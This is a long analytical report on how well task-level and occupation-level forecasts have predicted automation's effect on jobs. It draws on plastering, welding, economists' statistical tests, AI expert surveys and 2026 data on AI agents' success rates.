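German plasterers have sprayed gypsum plaster with mixing pumps for decades and still cover walls with it. The pumps made wet plaster cheaper and helped it compete with board. This suggests that machines did not cause the American decline, because if they had, plaster should have survived mainly in countries without them.

The material explains more, but only together with the type of wall it covers. Most American houses had timber frames, to which workers could fasten board directly. Most walls in Indian buildings are brick, block or concrete, and workers usually cover them with sand and cement plaster, which evens out rough masonry. To use board instead, a builder would have to glue it on or fix a frame to the wall first. Low wages in India also weaken the case for saving labour.

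Frames don't explain the timing of the switch from plaster to board, though, because 89% of the new American houses surveyed had frames in both 1940 and 1950, while plaster's share fell from 90% to 50%. Frames made the switch easy, but cheap board and a rush to build inexpensive houses brought it about. The differences by price in 1956 support this better than any comparison between countries, because buyers of cheap and expensive houses had access to the same machines and materials.

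Britain fits the material explanation less well. Its builders use a lot of plasterboard, but they often have a plasterer cover the whole surface with a skim coat two or three millimetres thick, where Americans would tape and sand the joints. British plasterers no longer apply the heavy undercoats, but they still have work. Plasterboard displaced more of the plasterer's work in the United States than in Britain because customs about the final surface differed.

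### Forecasting the wall instead of the work

In 1950, a forecaster scoring occupations might have rated plasterers as safe because the work takes skilled hands. A forecaster scoring tasks might have listed mixing, carrying, trowelling and scratching, and concluded that machines could soon mix plaster but not trowel it. Both would have been right about machines, yet within twelve years most new houses in the surveys had no plaster. A high score for automation risk would have predicted the decline, but for the wrong reason. Even a longer list of wall-making tasks would have given little weight to taping and sanding, the work that drywall robots now do. Redesigned printers and circuit boards caused the same forecasting problem in factories.

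The alternative is to forecast by function, in this case "give a room a smooth, fire-resistant wall that takes paint". A forecaster in 1950 could have done it in four steps:

1. List every method already on sale, including plaster on gypsum lath, gypsum board, fibreboard and plywood.
2. Compare their costs, site hours and fire ratings for each kind of building.
3. Project each method's share from past surveys.
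4. Multiply the shares by the expected amount of building and by each trade's hours per wall.

Murphy's figures allow a test of the third step. A common model of how one product replaces another assumes that the ratio of new to old grows at a constant rate. For every 100 plastered houses there were about 11 with dry wall in 1940 and 100 in 1950, a ninefold rise in ten years. After *t* more years the ratio *R* would be

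*R* = 9^(*t*/10),

and plaster's share would be 1/(1 + *R*). That gives 21% in 1956, when the real figure was 44%, and 7% in 1962, when it was about 19%. The model reaches both of the real shares about five years too early. Still, it would have warned an apprentice in 1950 that interior plastering was likely to shrink, which neither a list of tasks nor a judgement about machines would have done.

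The method would probably have failed in 1940. Sackett Board was more than fifty years old by then, but dry wall had reached only 10% of new houses, so a projection from that record would have shown slow adoption. The forecaster would have listed gypsum board but had no reason to expect the war and the housing emergency that followed.

The fourth step is difficult whenever the forecast is made. It requires hours per square metre for each method, but the Bureau's survey gave hours only for whole houses. It also requires an assumption about who will do the new work. A forecaster who correctly predicted plasterboard's share in Britain could still have been wrong about plasterers' work, which depended on whether customers would accept taped joints.

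Choosing the function also takes judgement. The railing shop's product could be described as "a welded steel railing" or "something that stops people falling off a balcony". A forecaster using the first description would study welding robots. The second description includes glass panels and bolted aluminium, which could replace the welder's work without any robot, but it includes so many alternatives that the forecaster would need sales figures to know which ones to study.

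## Statistical tests across all occupations

Welders, assemblers and plasterers make up a small part of the workforce, and studying other trades might have led to different conclusions. Economists have avoided this problem by testing automation forecasts on hundreds of occupations at once. Most of these tests compare forecasts with job growth, because governments count workers by occupation but don't count robots or automated hours that way. A forecast can be right about automation and still fail such a test because demand or international trade changed the number of jobs.

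### Frey and Osborne's scores and job growth

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the growth of 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. They accepted that the probabilities were not employment forecasts and tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly.

Employment grew slightly less in occupations with a higher predicted probability of automation. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0. At that rate, the number of plasterers (0.84) would have grown about 4.5 points less than the number of electricians (0.15). Occupations above the high-risk cut-off of 0.7 still grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% for the rest, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

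Coelli and Borland then added an older and much cruder classification to their regression. Economists have used it since the early 2000s to sort occupations into four categories, by whether the work is routine, meaning that it follows rules a programmer could write down, and by whether it is mainly cognitive or manual. The table shows how adding this classification changed the link between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and job growth. "Variation explained" is the share of the differences in growth between occupations that the regression accounts for.

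| Period | Predictors | Growth at probability 1 compared with 0 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–18 | Probabilities alone | −6.6 points | 2.4% |
| 2013–18 | Probabilities and four categories | −2.7 points (not significant) | 8.4% |
| 2013–18 | Four categories alone | – | 8.2% |
| 2010–18 | Probabilities alone | −7.1 points | 1.0% |
| 2010–18 | Probabilities and four categories | +1.9 points (not significant) | 6.3% |
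| 2010–18 | Four categories alone | – | 6.2% |

Knowing an occupation's probability would have added almost nothing to a forecast based on which of the four categories it belonged to. The categories did better almost entirely because routine cognitive work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by only about 1% from 2013 to 2018, while the other three categories each grew by 11 or 12%. Frey and Osborne also anticipated this weakness, with 81% of routine cognitive employment in their high-risk group. They were less successful with other kinds of work. For example, they put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

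The four categories would not have helped anyone forecast the trades in this report, because welders, assemblers, plumbers and sheet-metal workers are all in the routine manual category, which grew about as fast as professional work. The regression estimated each category's growth in hindsight, so it shows which classification fits the period better, but not what a forecaster would have predicted in 2013. Five years is also a short time to judge a forecast for "a decade or two".

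Coelli and Borland also tested Frey and Osborne's argument that the need for perception and manipulation would make jobs harder to automate, which was inconsistent with their scores for manual trades. Jobs in the third of employment with the lowest demands for these skills grew about six points less than those in the middle third, as the argument implied. But jobs in the third with the highest demands grew no more than those in the middle, so the evidence that dexterity protected jobs is weak.

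### Risk scores in 21 countries

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises a similar test by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez. They compared employment growth in 38 groups of occupations from 2012 to 2019 with risk estimates built from PIAAC, the survey in which workers report their own tasks. Jobs grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18% in the safer half.

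The OECD concluded that its estimates had predicted growth well, but the record for individual groups is mixed. The table ranks some of these groups by risk and by growth.

| Occupation group | Risk (1 = highest of 38) | Growth (1 = fastest of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation assistants | 1 | 2 |
| Assemblers | 3 | 8 |
| Metal and machinery trades, including welders | 11 | 35 |
| Building trades except electricians, including plasterers | 14 | 26 |
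| Electrical and electronic trades | 19 | 27 |

Metal and machinery workers were one of the few groups to lose jobs. Assemblers were among the groups most at risk, but their employment grew faster than average. In the same years, American assembly employment stayed well below its 2000 level. The group figures are averages that count every country equally, so fast growth in a few small countries with new factories could have raised the assemblers' figure considerably.

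Education may explain much of the gap between the two halves. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Professional jobs had been growing faster than manual jobs for decades, so a forecast that extended this trend without considering automation would also have predicted slower growth in the riskier half. Coelli and Borland compared the Oxford scores with a simpler alternative, and the OECD's estimates need the same kind of comparison before readers put much trust in them.

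When the OECD compared countries, however, those with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, and neither did those that added more robots. One possible reason is that higher productivity created jobs in other occupations. A country's total employment would then hide losses that appear when researchers compare occupations, much as an occupation's total can hide losses in one kind of work.

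### Occupations that writers named, and official projections

Handel (2022), in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined 27 occupations that books and papers on automation had named as about to be taken over by robots or AI, including truck drivers, translators, cashiers and welders. From 2008 to 2018, total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5%, close to the Bureau's projection of 7.8% and slightly more than the 6.6% growth across all occupations.

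The projections for single occupations were much less accurate.

| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Welders, including machine operators | −2% | −1% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Labourers and freight handlers | −1% | +27% |
| Surgeons | +17% | −30% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

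For the 26 named occupations with figures for both projected and actual change, the Bureau's projections were off by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Predicting no change for every occupation would have given an average error of 16.2 points, only slightly worse. The projections got the direction of change right for 16 of the 26. The projected total for the group was accurate because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

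The Bureau's record is still better than it sounds, because it was trying to predict everything that affects employment. Many of its worst errors had little to do with what machines could do. Handel reports that the Bureau's researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Splitting a telemarketer's job into tasks would not have helped forecasters foresee that customers would soon be able to block the calls. The researchers expected programmers to lose more jobs mainly because companies were moving the work abroad. The growth of online shopping probably explains much of the rise in freight handling.

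The Bureau's forecast for welders was one of its successes in that decade, but it had overestimated welding employment for 1995 by more than 160,000 jobs. It projected 487,200 welders and machine operators for 2029, starting from 2019 job counts and leaving out the effects of the pandemic. There were already 496,200 in 2024, but the count of hand welders fell by nearly 20,000 in 2025, which alone would bring the total back below the projection. A forecast can also get the total right but miss a change within it, as happened when machine operators lost jobs and hand welders gained them.

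Large changes in an occupation's employment are unusual, which makes cautious forecasts look good. About half of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% per decade over the next 19 years. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. A method that gives hundreds of occupations a high risk of disappearing will be wrong about most of them over a decade or two, unless the future is very different from the past.

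Several metalworking occupations were among the exceptions. Between 1999 and 2018, employment fell by 85% for drilling and boring machine operators, 65% for lathe operators, 47% for cutting and press machine operators, and 43% for sheet-metal workers. Outside the factory, employment fell by 90% for telephone operators and 80% for word processors and typists. Most of these job titles describe a single operation, so a forecast for the occupation is nearly a forecast for the task. Welders' work is more varied, which may be one reason so many of them remained employed despite the use of robots.

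The comparison does not prove this, because percentage changes tend to be larger in small occupations and trade also cut factory employment. Some of the lost jobs may also have reappeared under other titles, for example when one computer-controlled machine replaced a separate drill and lathe. Handel removed the occupations where he knew or suspected that a coding change had caused the fall, but he may have missed some.

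### How automated workers say their jobs are

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used how automated jobs were, rather than employment, as its main outcome. The data were 1,505 O*NET reports covering 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. Two published scores of vulnerability to automation, together with pay and employment, explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were rated. The 25 best predictors among 251 O*NET job features explained about 55%.

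*Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the strongest single predictor of automation was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. That feature describes a worker on a machine-paced line better than someone whose job AI might threaten. Scholl and Hanson found that the best predictors had not changed in twenty years, and that increases in automation predicted neither lower pay nor fewer jobs. Of the six relationships they examined, the only significant one linked more automation to more employment.

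The difference between 15% and 55% is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems. Saying that a machine sets the pace of a job is close to saying that the job is automated, and both answers come from O*NET's surveys. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features also makes the fit look better than it would on new data. The vulnerability scores were forecasts, whereas the ratings describe jobs as they already were, so a score could have fit the ratings poorly because it correctly predicted a new kind of automation.

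A more serious weakness of the ratings is that the points on the five-point scale, which runs from "not at all automated" to "completely automated", have no fixed meaning. An office worker who called a job "highly automated" in 1999 because it involved spreadsheets might call the same job "slightly automated" in 2019. Average ratings barely changed over the period, which could mean that automation did not increase or that people's standards for calling a job automated rose. Hanson acknowledges that automation may have increased greatly if those standards did change.

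Automated work can also drop out of the rating. Suppose a robot takes over all the long seams in the railing shop, and a machine operator looks after it. The welder now spends her week on awkward joints and repairs, so she could truthfully report that her job is less automated than before, even though the shop is more automated. The data also average fewer than two reports per job type, which makes it hard to tell a real change from a change of respondent.

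### Scores built from robots and patents

In *Robots at Work* (2015), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used counts of real robots. They matched a list of robot applications from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, to American occupations as they were in 1980. They labelled an occupation "replaceable" if robots could do its work, completely or in part, by 2012. They then calculated the share of each industry's 1980 hours worked in replaceable occupations.

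The share of an industry's workers who had been employed in jobs like welding and painting strongly predicted where firms installed robots from 1993 to 2007, in 14 industries across 17 countries. Industries with a larger share bought more robots. Over those years, the average number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48, and robot prices roughly halved. Of the tests described here, this is the most direct evidence that knowing what robots do helps to predict adoption.

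This prediction is not quite a forecast, because the list of applications dates from 2012 and a forecaster in 1980 would have had to guess it. The index also has only one value for each industry, repeated across the 17 countries, so the prediction rests on 14 different values rather than 238 combinations of country and industry. Hunt and Hunt expected in 1983, without such an index, that car plants would buy robots sooner than most other factories.

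Robots were also very unevenly spread. An early version of a reply to Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at work*, which has the same title, ranks combinations of country and industry by how many robots they added per million hours. The median combination added only 0.087 more than the one at the 5th percentile, while the one at the 95th percentile added 7.823 more than the median. An index could therefore do well by separating a few heavy users of robots from the other industries, even if it ranked those others incorrectly.

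Graetz and Michaels had a second such index, the share of work that involves reaching and handling. In the revised reply, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) found that higher values of one of the two indexes did not consistently go with more robots. They also got different results about which workers gained and lost when they studied only the industries that were adopting robots.

Employment was again harder to predict than adoption. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked, but some evidence that robots reduced the hours of low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers. Both results could be true if firms with robots sold more and hired more skilled people.

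Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) measures occupations' exposure to technology using patents instead of installed machines. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "weld" and "component", from patent titles and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly for a technology if its pairs are common in that technology's patents, and an occupation's exposure is an average of its tasks' scores. He scored exposure to robots, software and AI separately.

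Webb tested his measures of exposure to robots and software on American data from 1980 to 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot exposure was associated with a fall of 9 to 18% in an occupation's share of employment within its industry, and a fall of 8 to 14% in wages. Comparing occupations within the same industry helps separate automation from imported cars or a slump in car sales, which should affect everyone in a car plant. If welders do worse than other workers in the same industry, automation becomes a more likely explanation, though imports could also replace only the welded parts.

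A patent shows that someone has an idea worth protecting, but not that the machine works or that anyone bought it. Patent titles are also short. "Weld component" could describe a seat frame in a fixture or a bracket on a scaffold, so the score misses the differences that mattered most for welding robots. An invention that helps welders could also share as many words with their tasks as one that replaces them.

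A single exposure score combines the effects of technology that replaces workers and technology that supports them, even though these have opposite implications for jobs. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Technology and Labor Displacement* by separating labour-saving patents from those that support workers. Using government records that follow individuals, they found that workers exposed to labour-saving technology earned less afterwards, in both manual and office jobs. Exposure to supporting technology raised the affected groups' total pay, mostly because employers employed more people.

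### Work that changes while the job title stays the same

A test of job growth cannot detect automation that changes workers' tasks but not their number. Freund and Mann (2025) give the example of weavers, many of whom kept their jobs after the power loom arrived but spent more time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms.

Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, measured this kind of change in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They used a shift-share calculation, which divides the change in an average into two parts. If *s* is an occupation's share of employment and *a* is some feature of its work, such as the share of time spent on programming, the change in the average for all workers is

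Δ*A* = Σ *s̄* Δ*a* + Σ *ā* Δ*s*,

where Σ means adding up over occupations and a bar means the average of the two years. The first part comes from work changing inside occupations, the second from people moving between them.

In an invented example, a firm employs only welders and machine operators. Welders go from 80 to 85% of the workforce, and the time they spend on programming rises from 5 to 15%. Operators go from 20 to 15% of the workforce, and their programming time rises from 30 to 35%. Average programming time therefore rises from 10 to 18%. The first part of the formula (changes within jobs) contributes +9.1 points, and the second (shifts of workers between jobs) contributes −1.1. Someone who looked only at the share of workers in each job would conclude that programming was becoming less important.

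Freeman and colleagues found that most of the change in work happened within occupations. This is a serious problem for a forecast that treats each occupation as a fixed set of tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because O*NET's staff revise different occupations at different times. An apparently sudden change between two surveys may have built up over many years, and an occupation nobody has surveyed recently will seem unchanged.

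In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson compared task descriptions from the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with those in O*NET in 2018. The wording of the same task differs between the two databases, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close enough to it, and identified new tasks in the same way. They then linked the results to jobs and wages in 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018.

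Occupations that gained tasks tended to gain jobs, and those that lost tasks tended to lose them, as one would expect from an ordinary exposure score. But Autor and Thompson also measured how much expertise each task required. When the remaining work needed more expertise, wages rose and employment fell, and the reverse happened when it needed less.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
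|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping, and were left with problems that fewer people could solve. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. More people could then work as inventory clerks, so employment could grow even as pay fell.

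Lecture slides from MIT (2026) compare two occupations that each lose 25% of their tasks. Employment rises and wages stay flat or fall if the lost tasks are the expert ones, whereas wages rise and employment stays flat or falls if they are the inexpert ones. Both occupations would score 25%, so the score would not distinguish between these outcomes.

The same could happen to the railing shop. If a robot welded the difficult seams and left the clamping and loading to workers, the owner could hire people who can't weld. If it took over the grinding and left the repairs, the shop would still need a skilled welder and might have to pay her more.

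Other factors could explain the changes in clerks' employment. Online shopping expanded warehouses, which would have created stock-handling jobs regardless of how computers changed the work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because each became more productive and employers needed a limited amount of bookkeeping, though their model rules this out by assumption. Their broader result covers 303 occupations, so it doesn't depend on these two.

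Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise may suit manual trades less well. It treats a task as more expert if its description contains rare words that belong to a particular field. "Weld components in flat, vertical, or overhead positions" consists mostly of ordinary words, but welding overhead takes a lot of practice. Autor and Thompson also knew which tasks had disappeared by 2018. A forecaster in 1980 would have had to predict them, but could already have seen which of an occupation's routine tasks were harder.

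### What the tests can show about granularity

Several of these measures start from tasks, but none of the tests in the table has a separate outcome for each task.

| Test | What the measure describes | What the researchers compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Whole occupations | 701 US occupations, 2013–18 | Job growth |
| OECD | Workers' reported tasks, averaged | 38 occupation groups in 21 countries, 2012–19 | Job growth |
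| Scholl and Hanson | Whole occupations and their features | 832 US job types, 1999–2019 | Reported automation |
| Graetz and Michaels | Occupations matched to robot applications | 14 industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Robots per hour worked |
| Webb | Tasks matched to patents, averaged | US occupations within industries, 1980–2010 | Employment share and wages |
| Autor and Thompson | Tasks removed and added, averaged | 303 US occupations, 1980–2018 | Jobs and wages |

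Averaging task-level forecasts by occupation discards much of the information in them. Suppose two occupations each consist of two equally long tasks. In the first, each task has a 50% chance of automation. In the second, one task is certain to be automated and the other is certain not to be. Both occupations average 50%, so a regression on the averages can't distinguish them. But the second occupation will lose half of its work, while the first could lose all of its work or none.

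Averaging task ratings can cancel out some of their errors. If a rater's errors on thirty tasks are independent and typically 20 points each, the error in the average rating is typically 20/√30, or about 3.7 points. Building an occupation's score from its tasks could therefore improve an occupation-level forecast even if most of the task ratings were poor. The gain disappears if the errors are shared across tasks. Engineers who overrate robots by 20 points on every task will also overrate the occupation by 20 points.

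The results can't be ranked to find the best level of detail. Webb's robot scores did better in his test than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did in Coelli and Borland's, but Webb's scores covered one technology over thirty years, while Frey and Osborne's covered all computer-controlled equipment over five. Coelli and Borland compared a fine and a coarse classification on the same outcome, and the coarse one did better. Both classifications described whole occupations, so the result shows that four categories can be more useful than 702 separate scores, but it doesn't show whether forecasting by occupation is better than forecasting by task.

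Job growth is also a poor measure of automation for either kind of forecast, since the 2009 recession alone removed far more welding jobs than Hunt and Hunt expected robots to displace by 1990. For the same reason, someone who wants to know how many welders to train should probably start with an occupation-level projection that includes demand, trade and population, despite the errors for single occupations.

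A direct test would have the same experts rate both occupations and tasks, and it would need data on the share of each task that machines do some years later. The robot federation's records could provide some of this data for welding, since they classify robots by application, but they leave out simpler welding machines and the hours people spend welding by hand.

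## Forecasting AI by task and by occupation

No one has run that direct test for AI, but one series of surveys comes fairly close. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Collectively, the 1,714 who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116.

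### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Both questions used the same standard, that unaided machines do the work better and more cheaply than people, and both asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, points out that they were far apart in all three rounds.

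| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 dates are therefore old and more useful as evidence of how people answer such questions than as a guide to when AI will do all work.

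Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have thought of adoption, despite the instructions, because the occupation milestone was called "full automation of labor". If so, they must have expected firms to keep hiring people for decades to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. A commenter on the essay found this implausible, because a firm with a human chief executive would be slower than a rival that had automated the post. Respondents may also have expected a catastrophe to interrupt research, since only the task question told them to assume no such interruption. The essay's author doubts that many people read the wording so closely.

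The word "task" may also have suggested something narrow and well specified, or something done at a keyboard, while "occupation" suggested physical work and vague responsibilities. The examples could have strengthened this impression. Before the question about every task, respondents estimated dates for four items from a list that included folding laundry and writing a hit song. The group asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The essay's author thinks the meaning of "task" is the most likely explanation, and it seems to require the fewest odd beliefs from respondents. AI Impacts could test part of it by checking whether people who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates on the question about every task.

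The size of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts also depends on the statistics used. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. For those respondents, any date after 2073 is an extrapolation. At the 10% level, the two milestones are only ten years apart (2027 and 2037). Even within the task question, the 50% point was 34 years away for respondents given fixed dates and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pooled the task and occupation answers and got 2073. That is a reasonable summary if both groups were answering the same question, but the gap between their forecasts is a reason to doubt that they were.

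Forecasts for single tasks were not reliable either. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22. Three years later, electricians still wire houses, but in October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The respondents predicted the two tasks in the wrong order and overestimated the time needed for the theorems by about 19 years.

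### Newer forecasts that mix the two levels

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. It defined artificial general intelligence by both occupation and task. An AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

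The 2050 date is conditional on it happening this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would reach an overall probability of 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5/0.8), around 2057. A system could also meet the definition while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation. If the other tasks depended on those, firms would still need people in every occupation.

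The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, twenty years before they expected the broader milestone. This gap is easier to defend than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because software tasks in a test are a small and unusually tidy part of office work. Even so, AI may reach the software milestone before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier round the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of the year soon after the survey closed, though scores on other sets may be lower.

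Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predict employment in selected American occupations up to 2035, and their forecasts will be checked against official job counts. Metaculus will convert later counts to the 2025 occupational categories, so changes in how jobs are classified shouldn't decide the result. The forecasters mostly agree with exposure scores, and expect large job losses among lawyers, software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives. But they expect only a mild decline for teachers, who have high exposure scores, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. A more detailed list of teaching tasks would not have led to this adjustment. Because the forecasters consider robots as well as language models, they also expect robots to displace warehouse workers, who have low scores, by 2035.

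One forecast quoted on the hub puts total employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027 and 4% below it in 2035. Metaculus compares its forecasts with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% growth over the next decade, which it treats as a rough estimate of growth with little AI. A better way to separate AI's effect on jobs from other influences is to ask forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving. Metaculus has done this but has not yet published the comparison.

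### What an average success rate hides

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about how the company's own researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps such as writing and running code. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

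| Tasks given to agents | Period in 2026 | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

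The 46% is not an average of the 79% and the 25%, because OpenAI grouped the tasks by length in one calculation and by kind in the other. But a forecaster who saw only the 46% might well apply it to both kinds of work. Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand, checking an agent's work takes *c* hours, and a person starts again whenever the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is

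*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Using the agent saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. If both kinds of task take three hours by hand and one hour to check, for example, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time.

| Success rate used | Human hours per task | Change from three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 46% for everything | 2.62 | −13% |
| 79% for monitoring | 1.63 | −46% |
| 25% for serving code | 3.25 | +8% |

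A manager who used the average would hand over all the work and expect a small saving everywhere. The separate rates show that the manager should hand over the monitoring and keep the serving code. Real failures often waste less than this, since a person can reuse part of a failed attempt, but some do more damage because the checker misses them.

An average success rate can also rise when the agents have not improved. A team that delegates equal numbers of the two tasks would see a 52% success rate. If it learned from its failures and delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68%. OpenAI warned similarly about its own figures, because researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October. The doubling from 23% to 46% therefore mixes better agents with better choices about when to use them. Someone forecasting adoption might want the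 combined figure, but someone forecasting technical feasibility would have to separate the two effects.

Tests outside the workplace can give a different impression. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could do software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Five months later, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of similar length. The models, tasks and definitions of success all differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much tests exaggerate. But a forecaster who treated a test result as a success rate at work could be badly wrong.

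Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share reached 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, but it relies partly on Claude's own judgements.

Some of the unevenness seems to depend on how clearly someone can specify the work. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the leading agents still struggle with open-ended research. Its authors call that finding tentative and plan to enlarge their sample, so basing a long-range forecast on it would be risky.

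Averages are just as hard to interpret for robots. Suppose a robot tries ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 60 of the 100 attempts. It may have succeeded six times on every task, or it may have succeeded every time on six tasks and never on the other four. A factory could use the robot for six tasks in the second case, but might have no use for it in the first.

### Exposure, use and jobs

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from exposure scores instead of success rates. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues produced an influential set for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by having people and a language model rate O*NET's tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with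 at least half exposed. The ratings don't measure how often the model would get the task right in a particular office, which was what mattered in the example of monitoring and serving code.

Anthropic's Economic Index measures AI use by matching conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. In the first report, from early 2025, about 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in at least three quarters. In 2026 Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory combined usage data with the older exposure ratings and found that people used AI for far less than it could in theory do, and that unemployment had not systematically risen among the most exposed workers. These data cover one company's products, and they don't record whether anyone used Claude's answers or how many hours of work on each task remained.

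Use is low partly because adoption takes time. Metaculus puts the share of American workers who used AI daily at 15% in May 2026. It also notes that researchers disagree about the effect on jobs so far. A Stanford group argues that AI has already hurt early-career workers, while Yale's Budget Lab had not found strong signs of an effect.

AI can also affect two occupations differently even when their average exposure is the same. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used CVs and job postings to measure how exposed workers' tasks were to AI at different firms from 2010 to 2023. Demand for workers fell as their average exposure rose. But at the same average exposure, demand held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their time to their other tasks.

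Suppose two clerks each have five equally long tasks and an average exposure of 40%. The first clerk's tasks are all 40% exposed. The second has two tasks that AI can do entirely and three that it can't do at all. Despite the same average, the second clerk can hand over two tasks and spend the whole week on the other three, while the first still has to work on all five. The technologies in the study mostly predate today's language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of AI.

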